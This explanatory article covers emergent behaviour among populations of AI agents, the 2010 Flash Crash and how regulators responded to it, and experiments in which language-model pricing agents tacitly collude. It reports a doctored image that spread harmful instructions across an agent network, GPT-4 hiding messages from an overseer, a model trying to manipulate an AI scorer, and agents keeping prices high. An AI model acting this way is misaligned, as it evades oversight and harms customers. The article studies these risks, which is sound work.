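# Emergent behaviour in large populations of AI agents, and why human institutions struggle to keep up

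## What emergent behaviour in a population of agents means

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as posting a message, buying a share, editing a file or running code, and uses the result to choose its next action. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to continue any text it receives. An agent's owner is the person or organisation that sets it up and in whose name it acts. A population is any set of agents that can affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together.

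Agents form a population when they share an environment in which one agent's action becomes another agent's input. A company may arrange this by giving five agents one chat channel and splitting a job between them, but often nobody plans it. Two trading programs with different owners interact through a market, where each one's trades move the price that the other reads. Two coding agents interact through a shared folder when one overwrites a file the other depends on. Public platforms bring together agents whose owners have never heard of each other.

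### How agents differ from a human crowd

Crowds of people also do things that no member planned, such as panics and traffic jams, but agents add some features of their own. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect that as agents take over roles from people, networks will become larger because software is easy to copy, faster because agents read and act quickly, and denser because a general-purpose agent can deal with almost anyone. They give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its owner can choose later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if every diner has one, the booking system stops working, even though each assistant did what its owner wanted.

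Easy copying also makes the members of a population alike. A thousand agents may all be copies of one model, without the varied upbringings of a thousand people, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this by having ten agents on the same model bet on the answers to 50 questions. Such a group is usually considered equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, where n is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. Ten agents therefore count as ten forecasters if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. Copies of one model, Mistral, had a ρ of 0.833, which makes ten of them equivalent to 1.18 forecasters, and the figure across model families was about 1.4. The ten-agent market got 67.6% (± 5.2 points) of the questions right, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The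 gap is within the margin of error, so the safe reading is that the nine extra agents did not improve accuracy.

Mixing models from different developers may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, across three datasets, that more accurate models make similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem. However, Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of excess agreement researchers find depends on how they assume independent models would behave. The forecasting study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, and some of the correlation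 it reports comes from the questions rather than from similarities between the models.

Finally, other agents can write into an agent's context, the text it reads when choosing its next action. The owner's instructions and a stranger's message both arrive there, and the model can mistake one for the other. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents during their routine exchanges. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the population. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles at every step, twenty steps are enough to reach a million. Rumours also spread among people, but someone who hears a rumour does not usually carry out instructions contained in it.

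### Weak and strong emergence

Emergent behaviour is a pattern at the level of the group that arises from interaction and that nobody specified for any member. A termite cannot build a mound, and no termite carries a plan of one, yet the colony builds it. A mere sum does not count: a thousand agents that each send one email produce a thousand emails, and there is nothing to explain beyond the thousand separate acts. (Machine-learning researchers also call an ability "emergent" when it appears in large models and is missing from small ones. That is a different subject, about one model's size.)

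Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. A pattern is weakly emergent if one could in principle derive it by simulating the parts and their interactions, however surprising it looks. It is strongly emergent if no knowledge of the parts would be enough to derive it, even in principle; some philosophers think consciousness is like this. Emergent behaviour in AI agents is of the weak kind, because the agents are programs on ordinary computers. Someone who had every model, instruction and random draw, and the exact order of the messages, could rerun the episode and watch the same pattern form.

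In practice nobody has all that. Owners keep their instructions private, developers change their models, and a one-second delay in a message can change the course of a conversation. Testing the agents one at a time doesn't solve this, because it leaves out their interactions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about safety tests, stating that evaluations of single agents cannot predict collusion and cascading failures between agents. The "weak" in the philosophical claim therefore doesn't limit how much trouble the behaviour can cause.

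### Three tests of emergence

The word is easy to overuse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains how conventions across a whole population can grow out of local exchanges, and in the same chapter trains its readers to check whether terms such as "emergence" and "collective intelligence" really carry over from human groups. Three questions do most of the checking:

1. Does the pattern vanish when the agents cannot interact?
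2. Did a human ask for it?
3. Is the model repeating something from its training data?

An emergent pattern is one for which the answers are yes, no and no.

Hammond and colleagues mention a small, harmless example of emergent behaviour. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until both offered a biology textbook for $24 million. This can happen when one program prices slightly below its rival and the other prices well above, because each round then multiplies both prices by a number greater than one. Removing either program would stop the spiral. Neither seller wanted that price, and the programs could not have copied the behaviour from human writing because simple pricing rules don't learn from it.

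The agreement among agents in the ten-agent prediction market is not emergent, because it came from their shared model and did not require them to influence one another. The agents were all right together or all wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, which resembles herding. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* also ran agents separately, with no market to watch, and ten of those were again worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

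It is hard to separate the effects of interaction between agents from the effects of activity alone. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) took groups of eight identical copies of one model, gave each a short private brief, and had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. Before and after, every copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The answers of the copies that talked shifted more than those of copies that only received a brief, by 0.92 points in one scenario and 0.91 in the other, summed over five personality traits. Much of this extra shift came from activity rather than interaction, since copies that generated just as much text alone showed about three quarters of it (0.69 and 0.71). The remaining difference between the social and solitary copies was small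 enough to be chance.

In the same experiment, Zheng and colleagues treat each group of eight agents as one data point, because agents that have talked to each other are no longer independent observations. By that reasoning, a platform with tens of thousands of interacting agents also counts as one data point.

Outsiders often cannot tell from agents' output whether a human asked for a pattern. For example, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, seemed to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. Li (2026) concluded in *The Moltbook Illusion* that humans had overwhelmingly driven the stories that went viral.

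The question about training data is the hardest of the three, because language models are trained on so much text about how people behave in groups. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports human-like biases and price bubbles among trading agents built on language models, but leaves open whether these emerge from the trading or come from the training text. The bubbles ranged from almost nothing with DeepSeek V3 to severe with Llama 3.1 70B. This is some evidence against simple copying, though models with different training could also copy differently. The study adds that the distinction matters less for financial stability, because the mispricing is real either way. But the distinction does matter when choosing a remedy, because an owner can deal with a copied habit by changing the model, while a pattern that arises from interaction may call for different market rules.

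### Why numbers matter

In a population of n agents, each can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. About 1,200 OpenAI agents built a message board in July 2026, and a population of 1,200 can form 719,400 pairs.

The number of human overseers usually grows linearly at best, because organisations hire them one by one. Suppose a company employs one overseer for every hundred agents. With 1,200 agents it has 12 overseers, each responsible for 59,950 possible pairs of agents. If the company grows to 2,400 agents and 24 overseers, the staffing ratio stays the same, but there are now 2,878,800 possible pairs, or 119,950 for each overseer, about twice as many as before.

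The number of possible pairs is only an upper limit on how many interact. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, counted 27,269 agents in an early sample from Moltbook, enough for some 372 million pairs, but found that only 148,273 pairs had interacted. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much traffic to expect, but it does show how many pairs an overseer has to look among, since nobody knows beforehand which ones will matter. A shared channel can also bring many of these pairs into contact quickly, because each post is open to every member at once.

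### Ways for a population to go wrong

Hammond and colleagues give the most complete classification of what can happen in that space. They begin with three failure modes, which depend on the agents' goals and on whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite a common goal. In one experiment, researchers trained one driving model on the American rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

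Conflict arises between agents with different goals. It covers any outcome that could have been better for some agents without being worse for others, such as war or overfishing. When Piatti and colleagues had language models share fisheries, pastures and the right to pollute, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers who are supposed to compete. It may be hard to spot. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 slipped hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

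Behind these failures the survey places seven risk factors, which can operate whatever the agents' goals are:

- Information asymmetries: agents that know different things can mislead one another or fail to reach a deal that would suit them all.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, can transform the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of the people who deploy agents, can favour undesirable traits such as aggression or deceit.
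- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to each other can set off feedback loops and become unpredictable.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises miss out on mutual gains, while those that can may also make credible threats.
- Emergent agency: a collection of harmless parts can acquire goals or capabilities that none of them has alone.
- Multi-agent security: large numbers of connected agents create both new methods of attack and new targets.

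The categories overlap, and the survey does not claim that the list is complete. It covers dangers and leaves out almost all the benefits of agents working together, so it should not be read as a forecast. The evidence is also stronger for some categories than for others. Feedback loops have a long record in financial markets, but in February 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among agents built on language models, and they called their discussion of it speculative.

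### The scaling problem

The scaling problem is the gap that opens when agent activity grows faster than people's capacity to watch, judge and correct it. The gap widens as agents become more numerous and act faster. Hammond and colleagues point out that competition in trading pushes firms towards agents that act much faster than their human overseers, who then have little chance to react when something goes wrong.

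Using agents to monitor other agents removes the limit on headcount, and any workable arrangement will probably include some of it. But a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches is likely to share their blind spots, and it has to read text that those agents wrote. In a small test, Hammond and colleagues trained a model on 120 made-up documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another model, but never when told that humans would do the scoring. The documents had planted the idea, so the 4% doesn't indicate how often this would happen elsewhere, but the test does show that an automated overseer can be a target for manipulation where a human is not.

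People therefore still have to do some of the work, through institutions that developed around human speeds and numbers. People monitoring agents have to reconstruct what a population did from the records its members leave. Legal institutions have to find someone responsible when many agents, acting for many owners, together cause a harm that none would have caused alone. Organisations that review work by hand have to decide what to accept when work takes almost no effort to produce but as long as ever to check.

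## The Flash Crash of 2010: automated traders and the regulators' response

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, dropped by nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the temporary loss in market value at $1 trillion. The Flash Crash is the earliest well-documented case of automated systems interacting faster than people could react. The automated traders were simple programs rather than agents built on language models. They followed rules about price, volume and how much to hold, and affected one another only by placing orders and trading.

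### The afternoon of 6 May

The steepest fall began in the market for the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose value follows an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was worth about $50,000, and investors used it to bet on the whole market or protect themselves against a fall. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares. Their staffs jointly reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the core of that account and add their own study of the trading records.

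At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with traders already nervous, a mutual fund group started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. (Press reports named Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, but the staff report did not name the seller.) The group used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. Once they had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they began to sell as well, largely to one another. According to CFTC and SEC staff, who called this "hot potato" trading, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 but together ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

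Other buyers were leaving the market. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move so that someone could check what was happening. By 2:45:28 the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Terrence Duffy (2010), the head of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told the US Senate that just before this the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

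That drop set off an automatic safeguard at the exchange. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. The exchange then reopened with the same kind of auction it used every morning. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many small investors had standing orders to sell if a price fell too far, and these orders now reached a market with hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

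### Why no program had to malfunction

The selling program treated trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. That is usually reasonable, but on 6 May much of the volume came from high-frequency traders trading the same contracts with one another. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, and the program sells 900 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then trade contracts among themselves until volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has arrived. The extra contracts give the high-frequency traders more to trade, which raises volume again.

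The firms' safety rules created a second feedback loop. When the price fell, some systems stopped trading. With fewer buyers left, the next sale pushed the price down further, so more systems stopped trading. Each firm had good reason to pause when it could not trust the prices it saw, but together the pauses removed the buyers that all the firms relied on.

Kirilenko and colleagues provide the best evidence that the high-frequency programs were behaving normally. They sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by behaviour and picked out the 16 busiest of those that traded heavily but held little. They used only the three days before the crash, so that the crash could not affect who was in the group. They then compared, second by second, how the group's holdings moved with the price. The relationship was the same on 6 May as on the calmer days. Together, these accounts never held more than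 about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500, so an order for 75,000 was far too big for them to absorb.

The high-frequency traders could still do harm by behaving normally. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price fell further. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that these sales caused the fall, because prices and holdings influence each other.

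The crash passes the three tests of emergence fairly well. The five-second pause came close to an experiment on the first test, because it stopped the programs from trading with one another and the fall ended. But this was only one event, and buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices. On the second test, the mutual fund group wanted to sell contracts and had no reason to want a crash. The crash passes the third test easily, because these programs had no training text to repeat.

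### The dispute over causes

*The Telltale Trade*, Daly's column in the trade press, blamed the crash on an inopportune trade that could have happened to anyone, and denied that the cause was systemic. CME Group (2010) defended the trade, noting that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that more than half of it went through while prices were rising again. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales.

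These figures are compatible with the staff's account, but they measure the order against total volume, which counts a contract again each time it changes hands. The price depends on how many contracts someone has to take and keep. Kirilenko and colleagues found that long-term sellers outnumbered long-term buyers by about 30,000 contracts in the minutes before the crash. The program sold about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45, which was large compared with that gap despite being a small share of the volume. Most of the surplus went to traders who probably sold shares at the same time to protect themselves, which would have carried the fall from futures into shares.

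On 21 April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, and alleged that he had contributed to the conditions behind it. It charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, his program maintained sell orders that made up 20 to 29% of all E-mini sell orders on the exchange. It ran until 2:40 p.m. New York time, about five minutes before the low. He also placed 135 other large sell orders between 1:33 and 2:45 p.m., and cancelled 132 of them.

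Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016), admitted the allegations in the regulator's civil case. His admissions are stronger evidence of what he did than of how much it affected the market, because a settlement does not require anyone to establish what prices would have done without his orders. He had also stopped layering before the steepest part of the fall. CME Group (2015) responded to his arrest by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash. The study by Kirilenko and colleagues cannot determine his effect either, because its data contain only completed trades and most of his orders were never executed.

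Most likely, his orders further weakened an already weak market, and the large sale and the reactions to it caused the rest of the fall. This complicates the second test of emergence, because one human did want lower prices. But he wanted to profit from price moves, and his orders worked by misleading other traders and their programs.

### Price spikes too fast for people

People could watch the Flash Crash as it happened, but *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; published in revised form in 2013), by Neil Johnson and colleagues, describes price crashes and spikes that were over before anyone could respond. The researchers searched millisecond-by-millisecond prices for many US shares between 2006 and 2011. They defined a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times in a row and falling by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the equivalent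 rise. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day across all the shares they searched.

The pattern of events changed at durations below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a switch from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. Since nobody can intervene at such speeds, they conclude that protection has to come from rules chosen in advance.

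Some of the events counted may not have involved programs reacting to one another, because a single large order can also push a price down ten ticks in an instant if few buyers are waiting. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such events in the US market across several years and found that liquidity, meaning how easily one can trade without moving the price, played the dominant role. It also found common patterns in how the events unfold and prices recover. Low liquidity may therefore explain many of these events, but the advice to set rules beforehand applies whichever the cause.

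### How regulators responded

About 36 minutes passed between the start of the large sale and the recovery, but regulators took 12 days to publish preliminary findings, on 18 May 2010, and 147 days to publish the final report, on 30 September. For the preliminary report alone, the SEC worked through data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*.

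Even then, the investigators missed Sarao. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist at the time, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that the investigators had the exchange's entire order book but did not think to look for spoofing. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, Sarao explained his methods to the authorities after his arrest and helped them reprogram their detection software.

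Regulators introduced new rules in stages, without waiting for agreement on the cause. They extended circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit, from whole markets to single shares.

| Measure | Dates | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breakers | Pilot from June 2010 | Pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes |
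| Pre-trade risk checks | Adopted November 2010, in force from July 2011 | Require brokers to check orders against size and credit limits before they reach an exchange |
| Limit up-limit down | Approved May 2012, began April 2013 | Blocks trades outside a moving price band, usually 5% either side of the recent average for large companies, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
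| Revised market-wide circuit breakers | Approved May 2012, began April 2013 | Halt all share trading if the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close |
| Consolidated audit trail | Proposed May 2010, adopted July 2012; exchanges began reporting in November 2018 and brokers in June 2020 | Collects the history of every order, across all exchanges, in one database |

Market-wide breakers had existed since 1988, but they did not trigger in 2010 because the Dow fell only about 9%, short of the first threshold of 10%. The revised version stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Limit up-limit down, which replaced the single-stock pilot, has worked less well. On 24 August 2015 it produced more than 1,200 pauses, many of them in funds whose prices then became hard to compare with those of the shares they held. Pausing one security can thus cause problems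 in others. The audit trail should shorten the next investigation, but brokers began reporting to it only ten years after the SEC proposed it.

Regulators designed these rules for fairly predictable programs. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that trading firms that use more advanced AI might take similar positions and sell at the same time if they rely on similar models. It also said a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely. A price limit would still halt the resulting fall, but a strategy that a model has learned for itself may not be as easy to find and understand as the 9% rule was.

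### What made the response workable

Several features of financial markets helped, most visibly a central venue. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, so a five-second pause reached every trader at once. But shares traded on many exchanges, and if one slowed trading, orders could go to another. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that differing rules across the exchanges had made the disruption worse. Limit up-limit down dealt with this by imposing the same price bands on every exchange.

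Regulators also had a measure that everyone accepted, the price. It is public and continuously updated, and an exchange can compare it with a limit without knowing why it moved. The E-mini safeguard needed only a range of six index points, whereas designers of circuit breakers for AI agents must first find something comparable to measure. Price limits still don't catch everything, since Sarao could place and cancel orders for years without triggering a halt.

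Traders reached the market through registered firms, and each completed trade carried identifiers for the buyer's and seller's accounts, which let Kirilenko and colleagues sort all 15,000 accounts. These arrangements also gave penalties some force. The CFTC announced in *Release Number 7486-16* (2016) that a court had permanently banned Sarao from trading. He later avoided further prison because he had helped the government identify other cheats, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

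Finally, exchanges could undo some of the damage, because shares and money changed hands days after a trade, which left time to cancel it. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m. They picked this cutoff after the event, and an investor who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price did not get the sale cancelled. CME Group called for uniform standards set in advance, and in September 2010 the SEC approved clearer rules on which trades exchanges would cancel.

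## Pricing algorithms and marketplaces of AI agents

When sellers let software set their prices, the programs' reactions to one another can keep prices too high without anyone noticing. The Flash Crash, by contrast, was obvious and over within the hour. Sellers who agree to keep prices high are colluding, which competition law forbids. If they keep prices high without an agreement, by watching what the others charge, economists call it tacit collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, cites a sample of more than 1,600 bestselling items on Amazon, in which over a third of the vendors had already automated their prices by 2015.

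### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two shops, A and B, sell similar products that cost them $1 each to supply. Most of the experiments below use the same formula for how much each shop sells. With 100 potential customers, A's sales in each round are

100 × e^((2 − A's price)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − A's price)/0.25) + e^((2 − B's price)/0.25) + 1]

The first two terms in the square brackets measure how attractive each shop is, which depends on its price, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. A lower price wins customers from the other shop, but not all of them, because some people prefer the other product. The formula gives these results:

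| Prices | A sells | A earns | B sells | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.92 | 37 | $34 | 37 | $34 |
| A charges $1.65, B charges $1.92 | 63 | $41 | 21 | $20 |
| Both charge $1.47 | 47 | $22 | 47 | $22 |

A single owner of both shops would charge $1.92, the monopoly price. If the shops competed only once, they could not sustain that price, because either would earn $7 more by undercutting the other. When both charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Economists call this the Nash equilibrium, and it serves here as the competitive price.

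Undercutting can become unprofitable when sellers set prices repeatedly. Suppose that B responds to A's undercutting by charging $1.47 in the next round, that A does the same, and that both then return to $1.92. A gains $7 by undercutting but loses $12 in the round of punishment, leaving it $5 worse off. A longer punishment deters even impatient sellers. If δ is the value today of a dollar earned in the next round, and the punishment lasts forever, undercutting is unprofitable as long as 7 ≤ 12 × δ/(1 − δ), which holds whenever δ is at least 7/19, or about 0.37.

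This threat works as long as A expects B to respond to a price cut with another, without B announcing it or A accepting it.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could learn this pattern on their own. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge after each combination of recent prices. After every round, the program moves the score of the price it just charged towards that round's profit plus the discounted value of the best option in the next round. It usually charges the price with the highest score, but occasionally tries one at random. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

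Prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but was still substantial with three or four.

Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if rewards and punishments sustain them, since a program may also overcharge because it has learned badly. They point to an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. Short-sighted programs with no memory of past rounds could not have punished anyone, yet they restricted output even more than far-sighted programs with a memory.

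Critics doubted that this would happen in a real market, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. That would take centuries for a shop that changes its prices once a day. Calvano and colleagues replied that prices began to rise much earlier, but accepted that the time scale was an open issue. Researchers also disagree about what the programs had learned. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues, who showed that programs can appear to collude when they have merely not tried enough alternatives.

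### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training period, because their developers have already trained them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds in the market described above. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the previous 100 rounds, and could write notes for itself to use in the next round. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, and did not tell the agents that their competitor was a program.

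Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both versions produced prices above $1.47. With the reminder, the average price over the last 50 rounds was $1.69. Without it, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above $1.92, and the sellers' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked, the agents without the reminder also answered that lower prices sell more, so a lack of information does not explain the difference.

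Neither version appears to invite collusion, so a shop owner could easily choose the more harmful one by accident. The effect of a change in wording is also hard to predict. Fish and colleagues added to the second version that profit now is better than profit later, which should make future punishment a weaker deterrent. The average price hardly moved, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

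To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Plans to avoid price wars therefore explain part of the high prices, but probably not all, because only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars.

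The evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker than the evidence that they kept prices high. In the runs without the reminder, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was only about 1 cent lower. With the reminder, the response was about a fifth of a cent. Both responses are much milder than the punishment in the worked example, so prices may have stayed high largely because the agents were reluctant to cut them.

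The problem persists with newer models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions without the reminder, the average price was $1.79.

### More sellers and different models

Two copies of one model should find it easier to collude than a larger and more varied group. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using agents that ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Two agents told to value future profits settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. Three settled 36% above it, and four settled 11% above it. Five did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and their prices were only 3% above the competitive level.

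Differences between two sellers also lowered prices. The markup fell from 22% to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had no access to its rival's past prices. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never reached stable collusion. But a larger and a smaller version of the same model colluded about as well as two models of equal size.

The study's title may overstate how fragile collusion is. When Keppo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price, and the same differences in patience and data lowered that markup only to 36% and 42%.

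Lee put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest models from four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-nano and a DeepSeek model. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table gives some of the results. In the second column, 0% means sellers earned only competitive profits and 100% means they earned as much as a monopolist.

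| Sellers | Share of extra monopoly profit | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
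| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Having four sellers therefore does not guarantee competition. Low profits do not guarantee it either, since the GPT sellers mostly drifted to prices so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing models helped competition most when all four sellers used different models, but two Gemini and two Claude sellers made more profit than four of either. The differences between individual mixtures are uncertain, because most are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

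Lee also found that the sellers who raise the price do not gain the most. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept its price at about 1.85, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and earned more. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Like the weak responses in the GPT-4 experiment, this suggests that language models can keep prices high with little punishment of rivals that undercut them. Customers pay the higher price even if some of these markets are not collusive by the strict definition of Calvano and colleagues.

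The experiments do not all pass the three tests of emergence equally well. Nobody asked the agents to collude, but some of the agreement on prices arose because the sellers ran on the same model, not because they interacted. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00, and in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price stayed there, although each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. This resembles the agreement among identical forecasters in the prediction market. Language models' training data also includes plenty about price wars, and neither Fish and colleagues nor Keppo and colleagues claim to know how much of the behaviour comes from it.

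The markets in these experiments are also very simple, with one product per seller, constant costs and no new competitors. Fish and colleagues got similar results after adding random changes in demand and giving one seller a better product, but their markets were still much simpler than real ones. The best field evidence concerns older software. Assad and colleagues, whose work Lee summarises, studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This is the expected result if interaction between the programs raises margins. But the owners chose when to adopt the software, so other changes in their businesses may have contributed.

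### Marketplaces where agents also buy

The experiments so far use a formula in place of customers. Agents that shop for people bring their own habits to a market. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, describes a simulated market in which every buyer and seller is an AI agent. The buying agents search for businesses such as Mexican restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with them and choose among their proposals.

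The researchers recorded how often buyers accepted proposals based on their order of arrival, and all the models they tested favoured the first. This is a bias of individual models rather than an emergent behaviour, but it could change how a whole market behaves. If buyers tend to take the first proposal, a seller gains less from offering a better price than from replying sooner. Sellers would then have reason to compete on speed, as high-frequency traders do, and customers could get worse deals even though every seller is competing hard.

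Sellers could also manipulate some buyers' agents. The study concludes that such markets need ways to establish whom an agent can trust, and that small changes in the rules for searching and communicating can noticeably change the outcome. For example, a marketplace that collected all proposals before showing them to the buyer would remove the advantage of responding quickly, though the order in which it listed them could still affect the buyer's choice.

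Platforms may have little reason to correct these habits. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes Affonso's work on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping agents. Customers lose out even though the platform and the sellers have made no agreement.

Agents in a marketplace can usually also send messages, which removes the main obstacle to collusion in the pricing experiments. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. This collusion is easier to prove because the messages leave a record.

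### Why competition law needs an agreement

Competition law generally forbids agreements to fix prices, but a shop may charge a high price or follow a competitor's public price. Parallel prices alone are therefore not an offence. This is reasonable, because two petrol stations with the same costs will often charge the same price without colluding.

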